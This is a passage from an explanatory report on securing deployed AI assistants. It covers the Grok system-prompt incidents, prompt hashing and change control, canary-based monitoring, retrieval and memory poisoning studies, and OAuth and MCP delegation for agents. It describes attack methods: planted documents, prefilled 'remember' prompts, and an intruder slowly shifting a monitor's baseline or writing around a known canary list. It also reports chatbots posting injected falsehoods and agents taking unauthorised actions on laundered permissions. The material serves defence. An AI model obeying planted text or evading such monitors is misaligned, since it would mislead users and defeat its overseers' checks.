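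The programmer Simon Willison looked for the line about political correctness in the repository where xAI publishes its prompts, but did not find it anywhere in the history. Willison (2025) concluded in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that updating the repository by hand was inadequate and that xAI should make it update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live.

The repository sometimes worked as xAI had promised. On 15 July Willison (2025) recorded that the company had changed Grok 4's prompt and published the change. When asked for its opinion, the model had been searching for what Musk or xAI had said on the subject, and xAI added an instruction to rely on independent analysis. Of the eight companies compared in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), only xAI and Anthropic published system prompts for their leading models.

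The public copies of Grok's prompts in the repository have probably fallen out of date since then. SpaceXAI, as the company now calls itself, last updated them on 18 November 2025, but its GitHub page shows updates to other projects as late as 10 September 2026. The company also released a new model, Grok 4.6, on 12 August 2026 (Hall, 2026, *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6*). It is possible, but less likely, that no Grok prompt changed in those ten months.

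### Why a published prompt proves little

Even an up-to-date repository would show only what the company chose to publish. Software usually assembles the text that reaches a model from several sources when a user asks a question. Grok's published prompts are templates that software fills in and may add to. Anthropic's published prompts leave out descriptions of the tools its model can use.

A company can also change a model's behaviour without changing its prompt. The Decoder describes tests in April 2025, after xAI had withdrawn the February instruction, in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation. xAI said the prompt had not changed. Further training or output filters could explain the difference, but outsiders cannot tell. When someone asked for openness about such methods too, Babuschkin replied "Good point".

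Outsiders have a limited way to check whether a live service is running the prompt its company published. *Don't Change My View* (2025) applies Prompt Detective, a method by Levin and colleagues, to audits for political slant. The tester repeatedly puts the same questions to the live service and to the same model running under the published prompt. Software turns each answer into an embedding, averages the embeddings in each group and measures how similar the two averages are. It then shuffles the answers between the groups thousands of times. If random shuffling almost never produces averages as far apart as the real ones, the live service probably behaves differently from the model under the published prompt.

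A tester who found a difference could not tell from it alone what the cause was, which might be the prompt, the weights or some filter. A match would not rule out an instruction that applies to only one subject, unless the tester asked about that subject.

### Comparing the running prompt with the approved one

xAI itself has access that outsiders lack, and could check the prompt directly. Suppose the insurer's approved system prompt is a single line, and someone adds another:

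```
approved:  cite policy

running:   cite policy
           pay all
```

The toy hash from the cover-limits example gives 5097 for the approved text and 8114 for the running text. A monitoring program that compared the two values every minute would raise an alarm within a minute of the change, before many customers had read an answer.

In July, a hash of xAI's prompt file could have matched even with the old instructions present, because they came in through code. It is therefore safest for the program to hash the text just before it reaches the model, after the software has assembled the whole prompt. That text varies between conversations because it may include details such as the date or the user's name, so the program can assemble a test prompt with fixed values for these details and hash that.

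No such check covers text from users. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants* (2026) reports that in August 2026 people found they could make Grok post offensive messages by putting instructions in their X profiles. The company's own instructions could have matched the approved version exactly while this was happening.

The approved hash should come from a change-control system. Once a second person has approved a new prompt, a deployment program installs it and records its hash. No employee's account has permission to write to the live prompt, so every change must go through review. The NSA recommends that whoever revises a training dataset sign the revision, and the same practice suits prompts, with both the author and the reviewer signing.

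Companies usually keep a way to change the prompt without review in an emergency, such as when it is causing harm at night and no reviewer is available. Any use of this route should trigger an immediate alert. A simple program can check that each change to the live prompt has an approval and page someone if it doesn't. If the 3:15 AM change was an ordinary edit to a stored prompt, as xAI's wording implies, such an alert would have caught it immediately.

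### Canary prompts and the alarm threshold

Some changes do not appear in the system prompt, so the company also needs to monitor the model's answers. It can, for example, send the running model a fixed set of test questions, called canary prompts, and have a program flag any answer that is off topic or breaks a rule.

Suppose the insurer sends 200 canary prompts an hour, and on a normal day the program flags 1% of the answers, some of them by mistake. The average count is then two an hour, but it varies. If each answer has the same chance of a flag independently of the others, the probability of exactly k flags is

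```
P(k) = C(200, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(200 − k)
```

where C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of 200. This gives a probability of 27% for two flags, 9% for four and 0.3% for seven. The probabilities from eight upwards add up to about 0.001. If the alarm goes off at eight, it will therefore give a false alarm about once in 1,000 hours, or roughly every 40 days.

Suppose an intruder changes the prompt and 10% of the answers are flagged. The average count rises to 20, and the chance of a count below eight is about 1 in 2,000. The first check after the change therefore almost always catches it, within an hour.

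Smaller changes take longer. The table shows the effect of moving the threshold:

| Alarm at | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a rise to 2% | Chance that the first check detects a rise to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 flags | 2.6 days | 5 hours | Over 99.9% |
| 8 flags | 41 days | 20 hours | Over 99.9% |
| 10 flags | 2.8 years | 5.6 days | 99.6% |

People will soon ignore an alarm that goes off every two or three days for no reason. Against a crude intruder, a threshold of ten would work almost as well as a lower one, so the lower thresholds are worth their false alarms only if the insurer is worried about subtle changes.

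A standard formula can easily give the wrong threshold. In *Continuous Monitoring of Large-Scale Generative AI via Deterministic Knowledge Graph Structures*, Gupta, Haque and colleagues (2025) propose setting alarms at the past average plus some multiple of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. Here the standard deviation is about 1.4, so four of them above the average of two comes to 7.6, which again means an alarm at eight. If the counts followed a bell curve, a result that far above the average would occur about once in 30,000 checks, or every three and a half years. Small counts have a longer upper tail, so it actually occurs every 41 days.

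The calculation also assumes that flags are independent. If the assistant retrieves documents from a store, one odd document could spoil a dozen answers in the same hour, and false alarms would be more common than the table shows.

### What the canaries would have missed at xAI

Almost any set of ordinary questions posted on X would have exposed the May change, because Grok brought up South Africa in so many of its replies. xAI said the change was to the prompt of its reply bot on X, so the same test on Grok's own website might have found nothing wrong.

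The February instruction would have been harder to spot. Suppose that two of the 200 canaries were questions about who spreads misinformation, and that both answers were now flagged. The expected count would rise from two to about four, and an alarm set at eight would take nearly three days on average to go off. Users noticed the actual instruction sooner than that. The insurer can catch such a narrow change by also raising an alarm when any single canary fails several times in a row, whatever the total.

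In July, Grok's behaviour depended on the thread because its instructions made it take its tone from earlier posts. Polite questions asked in isolation might have received polite answers, so some canary prompts need to resemble the worst messages a service receives, including replies to hateful posts.

If no canary contains a backdoor's trigger, the backdoor won't change the count, however many questions the company sends. Finding such a backdoor in the weights requires a different kind of inspection, such as Microsoft's trigger scanner. An insider who has read the list of canaries can also write an instruction that doesn't change the answers to them, so the people who can edit the prompt should not be able to see the list.

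### More sensitive tests

Flags can miss large changes in an answer if the changes don't break any rule. *You've Changed* (2025) describes using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare simple features of the text, such as the number of words in each answer or the share of words longer than six letters. The test measures the widest gap between two distributions. If 30% of last month's answers had fewer than 50 words and 55% of today's do, the gap at that length is 25 percentage points. The method could tell language models apart and detect subtle injected instructions.

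Other researchers check for changes in the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the single letter "x", request one token, and record the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary slightly between requests even when the model has not changed, so the test compares averages from two periods, then shuffles the results between periods to judge whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. The team's benchmark altered five open models in 58 ways each, and an altered model scored higher on the test than an unaltered one about 91.5% of the time. The test could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

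One request an hour costs 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. But the benchmark compared two sets of ten replies, so at that rate a monitor needs ten hours to collect a new set. Fewer than a quarter of the services the team tried return probabilities. The benchmark also altered only weights, so it does not show how well the method detects an edited prompt.

A related group, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), removed the need to see token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* looks for "border inputs", questions on which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. A model's temperature setting controls how much chance enters into the choice of token. The probability of each token is proportional to e^(z/T), where z is the model's score for the token and T is the temperature. Suppose two tokens are tied and a small change to the model raises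 one score by 0.02. At a temperature of 1, the split moves from 50–50 to 50.5–49.5, too small a shift to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it moves to 88–12, and a few dozen requests are enough to see it.

If the model strongly favours one answer, lowering the temperature hides the change, because the model gives that answer every time both before and after it. To find inputs with tied answers instead, the researchers sent random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and kept those that gave more than one answer. For most commercial services, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. The method detected small changes about as well as probability tracking, at a thirtieth of the cost of the next cheapest method that uses only the text of answers.

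Both methods can reveal that something has changed but not what or why. An operator who has just approved a new release expects an alarm, so only alarms at other times are of interest. Checking whether a provider has substituted a cheaper model is a related problem, but it requires a reference copy for comparison.

Experiments on continuous alarms give a better idea of delays. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested a monitor by changing the stream of text reaching several safety classifiers, programs of the kind that would flag the insurer's canary answers. One test introduced paraphrased inputs, and another introduced mixed languages. The monitor eventually raised an alarm in all 800 runs. The researchers counted 694 as successes, because in the other 106 the alarm came before the change or also went off on an unchanged stream. False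 alarm rates ranged from 2% to 10%, depending on the classifier.

Typical delays were around 40 steps, and the slowest combination took about 94. A service with thousands of users handles that many messages in seconds, but a small team's assistant might take a day or two. A shorter comparison window cut the average delay by about seven steps but raised false alarms slightly, the same trade-off as in the canary table.

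### Slow changes, abrupt changes and a patient attacker

When monitoring raises an alarm, someone has to decide whether the cause is an attack. The NSA's rule of thumb is that slow change is probably drift and abrupt change is probably interference. The May incident fits this rule. The July failure was just as sudden and at least as dramatic, but xAI attributed it to a faulty update with no attacker involved. The February change was also sudden, but it was so narrow that it would hardly have affected an overall measure of accuracy, and the employee who made it apparently meant well.

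Not all of NSA's own examples of drift fit either. In one, an upstream system switches from miles to kilometres, which would change the data suddenly.

Abrupt changes are also common. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 commercial services hourly for more than four months and found 37 likely changes. At the provider Fireworks, the average service changed about twice a year. Nearly all of these changes were presumably updates or repairs. If a typical service changes abruptly once a year for ordinary reasons and attackers reach one service in a thousand each year, an abrupt change with no other information is about a thousand times more likely to be ordinary. The change record helps distinguish the two, since a change ten minutes after an approved release was probably caused by that release, while a change at 3:15 AM with no release warrants prompt investigation.

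The rule is least reliable against a patient intruder. Suppose the insurer recalculates its normal flag rate every week from the week before, and an intruder with access to the prompt makes the answers slightly worse each week, so that the flag rate rises by a tenth. In the first week the rate goes from 1% to 1.1%, and the average time between alarms drops from 41 days to 23, which looks like bad luck. The insurer then adopts 1.1% as normal. After 24 weeks the rate is almost 10%, although no week looked much different from the one before. The original alarm would have caught a rate that high within an hour.

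Keeping the baseline fixed at the original 1% defeats this attacker, because the rate reaches about 2% in the seventh week and the alarm at eight flags then goes off within about a day. A running total, which engineers call a cumulative sum or CUSUM, works even better. Each hour the program adds the number of flags to the total and subtracts three, but never lets the total fall below zero. At the normal rate of two flags an hour, the total keeps falling back to zero, but at four an hour it climbs by about one an hour. An alarm set to go off when the total reaches 15 would detect a sudden doubling in about 15 hours and would go off falsely less than once in ten years.

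All this depends on a baseline recorded while the system was healthy. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes attempts to detect changes in models whose reasoning was already deteriorating as conversations grew longer. With thresholds set to allow 5% false alarms, the best detector in one study found 6.7% of the changes, barely better than chance. In a second study, on dialogues, the conversations meant to represent normal behaviour also deteriorated, starting with the first turn, before the detectors began to learn what was normal.

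A company can't keep one baseline for ever, because every approved update changes what is normal. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) reports simulations in which a small language model was replaced with an even smaller one. The monitor's miss rate was 9.9%, just inside the 10% target, when its limits were reset for the new model, but 16.4% with the old model's limits. The paper's alarm is also designed to keep the total chance of a false alarm below 5% however long it runs, whereas the hourly canary check would produce about nine false alarms a year. An intruder could exploit a baseline reset, so it should follow only an approved release and need a second person's agreement, as a new prompt does.

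Even with the best of these tests, a company may take a long time to notice a fault. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues cite bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone identified them, even though they affected 16% of requests to one model at their peak.

### Logs that the editor cannot edit

An alarm alerts the company to a change in the prompt. To find out who made it, investigators need a record that the person could not have altered. For each change, the log should hold the account that made it, the time, the hashes of the old and new text, and the reviewer's name. An entry with no reviewer would show that someone had bypassed the review process. The program that writes the log should run under an account that no prompt editor controls, and another department or company should hold a copy of the latest hash in the log's hash chain.

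The log is of little use unless each account belongs to one person. If six engineers share one deployment password, any of them could have made the change logged at 3:15 AM. Even a personal account shows only whose credentials were used, so investigators would also want to know which device the change came from and whether the employee was at work.

The company should also record Grok's answers, each with the hash of the prompt that produced it. The Decoder reports that X appears to have deleted Grok's replies about South Africa, which left outsiders with screenshots. On 15 May, the day after the change, Grok also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. According to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, the company attributed that answer to the same unauthorised change. This explanation may well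 be right, since an instruction to distrust mainstream accounts could have had that effect. If the answer had been logged with the prompt's hash, xAI could have quickly confirmed the explanation or ruled it out, and an auditor with access to the log could have checked.

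## Company assistants that read documents and keep memories

Few people can edit a company assistant's system prompt, but the assistant answers from documents that almost any employee may be able to change. Some assistants also keep memories, which carry what the assistant reads in one conversation into later ones.

### From a document to a passage in the prompt

The assistant finds documents by comparing their embeddings with the embedding of the question. Beforehand, software splits each document into passages of perhaps a hundred words and stores each passage with its embedding in an index. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic.

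Suppose the insurer requires a second approval for any payment to a repairer above 50,000 rupees. A claims officer asks whether a payment of 200,000 rupees needs one, and the embedding of her question is (2, 3, 0). The software multiplies each of these numbers by the matching number in a passage's embedding and adds the results:

| Passage | Embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Payment policy: approval limit | (2, 2, 0) | 4 + 6 + 0 = 10 |
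| Directory of approved repairers | (2, 0, 1) | 4 + 0 + 0 = 4 |
| Cover for burst geysers | (0, 0, 3) | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 |

If the software copies the two highest-scoring passages into the prompt, the model reads the policy and the directory and answers yes. The score measures only how close a passage is to the question, not who wrote it or whether anyone approved it. A new notice worded much like the question might have the embedding (2, 3, 0) and score 13, ahead of the policy.

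### An ordinary edit to a payment policy

Only the 300 people in claims and finance can open the folder that holds the payment policy. All 300 can also edit it, because whoever set up the folder wanted them to be able to correct mistakes. One of them changes the threshold for a second approval from 50,000 to 500,000. That night the indexing software replaces the old passage with the new one. The next morning the assistant tells the officer that her payment needs no second approval, and quotes the altered policy.

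No access control failed, because the employee logged in with his own password and had permission to edit the file, and the officer had permission to read it. The model's weights and system prompt were also unchanged. A colleague who opened the policy might have remembered the old limit, but the officer saw just one quoted sentence, and the quotation made the answer more convincing.

Letting only two people edit the policy would prevent this edit but not the planted notice. An employee could still save a notice in any other folder that the assistant indexes and make it readable by everyone. Limits on reading would not protect against this, because every officer is allowed to see the notice. The insurer therefore has to account for everyone who can add text to anything in the index, including customers whose support tickets end up there.

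### Five texts among 2.7 million

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) showed in *PoisonedRAG* that adding a few texts to a large collection can make a model give an answer the attacker chose. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering from retrieved passages.) They chose 100 questions and a wrong answer to each, then added five texts supporting each wrong answer to a collection of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages. Their attacker could not read the collection or send questions to the model, yet Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4 each gave the chosen wrong answer to 97% of the questions.

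The size of the collection gave almost no protection. With 21 million passages and the same kind of questions, the attack still succeeded 95% of the time. A planted text is retrieved if it scores higher than the few passages relevant to its question, so the millions on other subjects make no difference. Once retrieved, it must also lead the model to give the attacker's answer.

The second task was easy in this experiment because, on average, 96% of the five passages the software retrieved per question were planted, so the model usually saw little or no evidence for the right answer. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that the attack works only when planted texts outnumber correct ones among those retrieved. Zou and colleagues found that the attack was less effective when the software retrieved more than five passages. It also succeeded less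 often, 52% to 72% of the time, against an agent that reasoned step by step and searched as it went.

The defences tested were simple and mostly ineffective. Rewording the question before the search reduced the attack's success rate from 97% to 87%. Hashing the texts and removing exact duplicates had no effect, because the attacker had generated each text separately. A filter for unnatural prose also did badly, because GPT-4 had written the false statements and they read as smoothly as the genuine passages. A filter strict enough to catch most of the false statements would also have removed a large share of the genuine passages.

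### One planted document against newer models

Later studies gave the attacker a single document, which has to compete with correct passages in the same prompt. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, tested GPT-5-mini on 921 questions. The planted document described the right answer as outdated and the wrong one as the latest information. Korn counted only the questions that each assistant answered correctly without the attack:

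| How the assistant used the documents | Attack success |
|---|---|
| One search, ten passages, one answer | 81.9% |
| The model could search again and open documents | 43.8% |
| The model worked through a much larger set of related passages, using program code | 24.4% |

All three designs answered about 92% of questions correctly before the attack, so their differences under attack come from how the assistant handled conflicting evidence. In a fourth design, a separate copy of the model read each passage and the copies then debated. Korn's version gave no definite answer to 41.4% of questions even without an attack, so it would be of little use to a claims officer.

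Korn also planted false passages that contained nothing to discredit other sources, to represent honest errors and conflicting versions of a policy. A single search found such a passage for about 61.5% of questions. When it did, the model gave the wrong answer to 49.3% of the questions it would otherwise have got right. An insurer can therefore get wrong answers without any attack if it leaves last year's payment policy in the index beside this year's.

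Newer models do not reliably resist planted documents. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) compared five kinds of planted document on eight models. GPT-5.5, the newest of them, repeated the wrong answer in 31% to 44% of cases when the document named the right answer and denied it, and in 69% to 91% when the document presented the wrong answer as an update. The researchers suggest that a model can use its training to recognise a false fact but can't tell whether newer information has replaced a true one. This is a problem for companies, because every genuine change of policy is an update that the model wasn't trained on.

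These percentages are somewhat too high because the test counted any reply containing the wrong answer, including replies that mentioned it only to reject it. Smaller studies are weak evidence about which model is safest. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports success rates of 46.7% for GPT-5.3, 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 93.3% for Llama 4. It used only 15 scenarios per model, so the difference between the first two is just two scenarios.

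Zhurekbay and colleagues also tested five defences, though not on GPT-5.5. The table shows how often the fake update succeeded against GPT-5.2 on three sets of questions:

| Defence | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 91% | 80% |
| Reword the question | 79% | 94% | 74% |
| Filter out passages that look inconsistent | 72% | 74% | 69% |
| Tell the model to be sceptical | 20% | 37% | 16% |
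| Answer from separate groups of passages, then vote | 20% | 33% | 12% |
| Have the model compare passages with its own knowledge | 4% | 7% | 8% |

The last defence's excellent results may not carry over to the insurer, because the test questions were about general knowledge, such as the number of episodes in a television series. GPT-5.2 may have learned many of those answers in training, but its training did not include the insurer's approval limit. Voting has a similar weakness, because it needs several passages with the right answer and the insurer may have only one. Results also varied by model. On GPT-5-mini, comparing passages with the model's own knowledge still let the fake update succeed 52% to 77% of the time.

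Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, ran the same questions with and without planted text, and with and without each defence. The defences prevented some attacks but also introduced wrong answers, which the usual success rate does not show. The insurer should therefore try any such defence on its ordinary questions first.

### Copying permissions into the index

With document-level authorisation, a search returns only passages the user is allowed to read. When the indexing software splits a file, it has to copy the file's permissions onto every passage. *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search (preview)*, from Microsoft's documentation, describes how the search service then checks those permissions. The application sends the user's access token with the question. The service reads the user's identity from the token, looks up their groups and builds a filter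 from both. It returns a passage only if the passage's list of permitted readers includes the user or one of their groups.

If the service can't complete this check, it returns an error instead of a partly filtered result. Until November 2025, its preview versions returned every document in the index when an application sent its own key without the user's token.

Some systems search first and check permissions afterwards. If a user is not allowed to read eight of the ten best passages, the software discards those eight and answers from the other two, even though passages the user is allowed to read could rank just below the top ten. The forbidden text also leaves the database before the check, so a mistake in the application can expose it. The survey *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026) cites a study in which searching before checking permissions exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries.

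Having the database check permissions during the search avoids the problem. In a simulation of application bugs, *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) found leaks in two of 1,000 queries with filtering in the application and none with filtering in the database, a difference that could be chance. A better reason to filter in the database is that the same rule then applies to every application that uses it. A company could instead build a separate index for each role, but a passage shared by five roles would then take up five times the storage (*Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, 2026).

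Copied permissions can go out of date. Suppose Meera moves from finance to marketing, and an administrator removes her from the finance group. Azure looks up her groups when she asks a question, so she should soon lose access to the group's files. But if the administrator removes the whole finance group from a folder, Microsoft says its SharePoint indexer does not automatically update the copied permissions for files that inherit theirs from that folder. Until someone orders a resync, finance staff can still read those files through the assistant, even though SharePoint would refuse them. Microsoft recommends querying SharePoint directly when its full permissions are needed.

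### Memories that outlast the conversation

An assistant with memory saves facts and preferences and adds them to later prompts. A false memory can therefore affect the answers its user gets a month later, whatever the subject, whereas a false policy document misleads people who ask about that policy.

In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that businesses were trying to exploit assistants' memories for advertising. Over 60 days, its researchers looked at links in emails and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, designed to plant something in an assistant's memory. Typically, a button offering to summarise a web page opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, which asked for the summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were real businesses, including some in health and finance and one that sold security products.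 Free tools let website owners add such a button without writing any code.

The 50 prompts were attempts, and Microsoft does not say how many worked. Their effect varied between assistants and over time, and some previously reported behaviours no longer occurred. The count includes only links that Microsoft saw in emails.

Authentication does not stop this method, because the request comes from the user's own session after she clicks the button. Microsoft advises users to look through their saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. It advises security teams to search for links to assistants that contain words such as "remember". If an assistant asked before saving each memory, users could see the attempt immediately, although they might soon start agreeing without reading.

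Academic studies report much higher success rates for attacks. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) cites an earlier attack called MINJA, which planted its records more than 95% of the time and changed the agent's behaviour more than 70% of the time on most datasets. It notes, however, that those tests largely used idealised conditions. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) objects that a MINJA attacker would need a user's credentials. It adds that another published attack works only if the agent stores the same text hundreds of times, which simply removing duplicates would prevent.

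*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and recalling memories freely helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more ways to attack. Defences against prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model reads) covered only part of the problem. *MemPoison* (2026) found that checking memories before saving them becomes much less effective when an attacker splits the harmful content among several entries or makes it dormant until a certain context appears.

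Memories need permissions as well. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) proposes that an assistant should recall information only for people who were present when it was recorded, unless the information is public. If Alice and Bob discuss a claim with the assistant together, it can later mention that conversation to Bob alone, but not what Alice told it privately.

### Tagging text with its source and a hash

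*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) proposes wrapping each piece of outside text in tags, to help the model tell it apart from its instructions. The tags show whether the text came from a user or a tool, and carry a hash computed from details such as the text and its origin. Software checks the hash before the model reads the text, and can reject text that fails and log text that passes. The prompt also instructs the model to distrust anything inside the tags.

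A valid hash shows that the text has not changed since the software tagged it. The edited payment policy passes this test. Suppose the policy is a single line giving the limit in thousands of rupees, and the tag uses the toy hash from the cover-limits example:

| Version | Text | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | limit 50 | 9798 |
| After the edit | limit 500 | 3738 |

The assistant retrieves the edited line, tags it with its hash, 3738, and checks it a moment later. The hash still matches, so the model receives the line with a valid tag and an accurate source. The check would have failed if the insurer had stored the original line's hash, 9798, when the finance director approved the policy and compared every retrieved copy with it. Like the hash of a downloaded file, the stored hash also needs a secret key or a signature to stop a forger from replacing it.

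Neelou and colleagues describe an invoice with a hidden instruction to replace the supplier's bank account number. In their account, the hashes give investigators a history, while other measures, such as requiring a person to confirm bank details, provide the protection. They say the instructions to the model significantly reduce successful attacks, but they give no measurements and concede that some models may follow the instructions only partly.

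An assistant can also misrecord a message from an authorised person. For example, a manager might approve one payment to a repairer, and the assistant might summarise this as standing approval for payments to that repairer. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) tested a filter that kept a remembered permission only if the permission cited messages from people entitled to grant it. The filter removed most permissions that came from the wrong people, but it did not check what the messages said. Agents relying on 30 false permissions that had passed the filter took unauthorised actions in 58 of 60 trials, but took none when they had accurate memories.

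### Quarantine, versions and rollback

The insurer can quarantine new documents, keeping them out of the assistant's searches until someone approves them. Like the waiting period for software packages, quarantine depends on somebody examining the material in the meantime. The document's owner could approve a new payment policy in minutes, but nobody can approve thousands of claims notes a day. The insurer could therefore divide the index, putting policies in a small collection with few editors. The assistant would answer questions about company rules only from that collection. Claims notes would become searchable at once, but only for questions about their own claims. The assistant could then no longer use the planted notice to answer the payment question, wherever an employee had saved it.

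Software can help the reviewer by adding the new document to a copy of the index and running canary prompts on that copy. If the answer about a payment of 200,000 rupees changes from "yes" to "no", the policy's owner has to confirm that the company raised the limit. This check would catch both the notice and the edit to the policy, if changed documents go through quarantine like new ones.

Versioning means keeping every earlier text with its hash, author and approver. When someone discovers the false limit, the insurer restores the approved version and indexes it again. It must also remove the false passage from the index, clear any cached answers based on it, and find memories that repeat it. Otherwise, an assistant that saved "second approval needed only above 500,000" in March will keep using that limit after the document is corrected.

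Marking a memory as revoked has no effect unless the software checks the mark. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), several AI agents shared a store containing a revoked record. Ordinary searches still returned it, and the acting agent took the unsafe action in 354 of 810 runs. When every search excluded revoked records, the number fell to zero. Without that filter, a second agent reviewing the decision helped little because it read the same revoked record. In a variant where the acting agent kept no journal of its decisions, the reviewer still agreed with 82% of the unsafe decisions. A human or machine reviewer therefore needs a source that the suspect record cannot have affected.

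Agents' journals make rollback harder because a note about a decision can outlast the record that led to it. Each saved note should list the records it came from, so that revoking a record also revokes whatever depends on it.

The insurer also needs to know whom the false limit misled. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposal for governing company AI systems, calls for logging every retrieval with the user's identity, the query, the access decision, and the identifier and version of each source. The insurer could use such a log to list every officer whose assistant retrieved the altered policy, and then check the payments they approved.

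## AI agents acting with delegated credentials

An agent can act on its own wrong answer, whereas a claims officer who gets a wrong answer from an insurer's assistant still decides what to do with it. If the insurer lets the assistant write to the claims database, the assistant becomes an agent that works under an officer's authority, reads text from customers and repairers, and changes records. Removing any one of these three features would make the agent much safer, but an agent that read no outside text or changed no records would save the officers little work.

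Agents also make permissions harder to plan. The owner of a conventional program can list the permissions it needs, because the program follows steps its programmer wrote. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, points out that an agent with a broad instruction may try several ways to reach its goal, using tools or data nobody expected.

### From an officer's consent to a log entry

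The quickest way to let an agent work for an officer is to give it her password, and NIST reports that this is already common. The agent can then do everything she can, and the log shows only her name. OAuth, a standard for granting one program limited access to another, lets her delegate part of her authority without sharing her password.

Suppose an officer called Asha asks the agent to record a repairer's estimate on claim 4471. The delegation works like this:

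1. The agent contacts the claims service without a token. The service refuses, names the permissions the request needs (reading claims and adding notes) and gives the address of the insurer's identity service.
2. The agent makes up a secret, "owl 7", and opens Asha's browser at the identity service. It sends the secret's hash, which is 9347 with the toy function from the cover-limits example.
3. Asha logs in. A page asks whether the claims agent may read claims and add notes on her behalf, and she agrees.
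4. The identity service sends a one-time code back to the agent through her browser. The agent returns the code with the secret. The service hashes "owl 7", gets 9347 and issues a token. Someone who had intercepted the code could not exchange it without knowing the secret.
5. The agent repeats its original request with the token attached.

The token might contain these details, under the identity service's signature:

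| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Person | Asha |
| Program acting for her | Claims agent |
| Valid at | Claims service |
| Permissions | Read claims, add notes |
| Expires | 10:15 |

The claims service runs the usual checks on the token and confirms that the token is meant for this service. It must also check Asha's own permissions, because the agent can do only what she is allowed to do and has delegated to it. She can read only the claims in her own queue, so the agent can read only those too. She can approve payments, but she did not delegate that permission, so the agent cannot.

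The log then records that at 10:04 the claims agent, acting for Asha, added a note to claim 4471. If the note is wrong, an investigator can see that Asha did not type it. NIST wants every agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates it, because shared credentials make it impossible to tell an agent's actions from a person's.

The agent may still have access after the token expires, because the identity service can also issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the agent uses to get new access tokens without asking Asha again. The insurer needs a way to revoke the refresh token when she changes jobs or the company retires the agent.

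NIST also mentions Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), which ties a token to a private key that the agent holds. The agent signs each request with the key, so a thief who has copied only the token cannot use it. Malicious code on the agent's machine might still get the agent to sign requests, much as the code inside TanStack's release workflow could use that workflow's permissions.

### The Model Context Protocol's rules

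Agents often reach databases, mail systems and other tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard format for offering tools to a model. Because the format is shared, a company can connect an agent to a new tool with little extra programming. The insurer would connect its claims database through an MCP server, which sends the agent's software a list of tools. The model chooses a tool, and the software calls it and gives the model the result.

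The current version of the Model Context Protocol dates from 28 July 2026. Its rules in *Authorization* (2026) adapt OAuth, and the steps in Asha's example follow them. When the agent's software requests a token, it must name the server the token is for, and a server must reject any token issued for another. If Asha also connects her agent to a calendar server run by a small company, that company cannot use the token it receives to access the claims database.

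An MCP server also must not forward a token it has received. If the claims server needs something from the payments system, it has to obtain a separate token, according to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026). One reason is that, with forwarded tokens, the payments system's audit log could attribute a request to someone other than the server that sent it.

The agent can start with few permissions and ask for more. If Asha later tells the agent to change the claim's status, the server rejects the request and returns an error identifying the missing permission. The agent's software then takes her back to the consent page.

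Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists a new requirement for an agent's software to check which identity service a reply came from, if the reply names one, before redeeming an authorisation code. This prevents a malicious identity service from collecting codes that an honest one issued. The protocol has also dropped sessions, so a server that needs to remember unfinished work gives the agent a reference number for it. The server must not accept that number as proof of identity, because anyone who guessed it could then alter another officer's half-completed claim.

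Several of the protections that matter most to the insurer are only recommendations:

| Rule | Status in MCP |
|---|---|
| Use authorisation at all | Optional |
| Reject tokens issued for another server | Required |
| Never forward a received token | Required |
| Issue short-lived access tokens | Recommended |
| Request only the permissions a task needs | Recommended |
| Let a person refuse a tool call | Recommended |
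| Announce changes to the list of tools | Recommended |

A server that checks no tokens can still conform to MCP, so the insurer learns little about a product's security from its MCP support. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* argues that agent identity, delegation and audit remain outside the specification and are therefore the user's responsibility. This is largely right, although Tigera is a security vendor with an interest in saying so. The specification covers how an agent obtains and presents a token, but the insurer must itself ensure that the token names both Asha and the agent, and that the claims service logs both.

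### Two kinds of confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority by someone who lacks that authority. *Security Best Practices*, from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), describes how this can happen to a server. For example, an MCP server might connect many different agents to an outside document store. The server uses one fixed identity with the store, whichever agent is behind the request.

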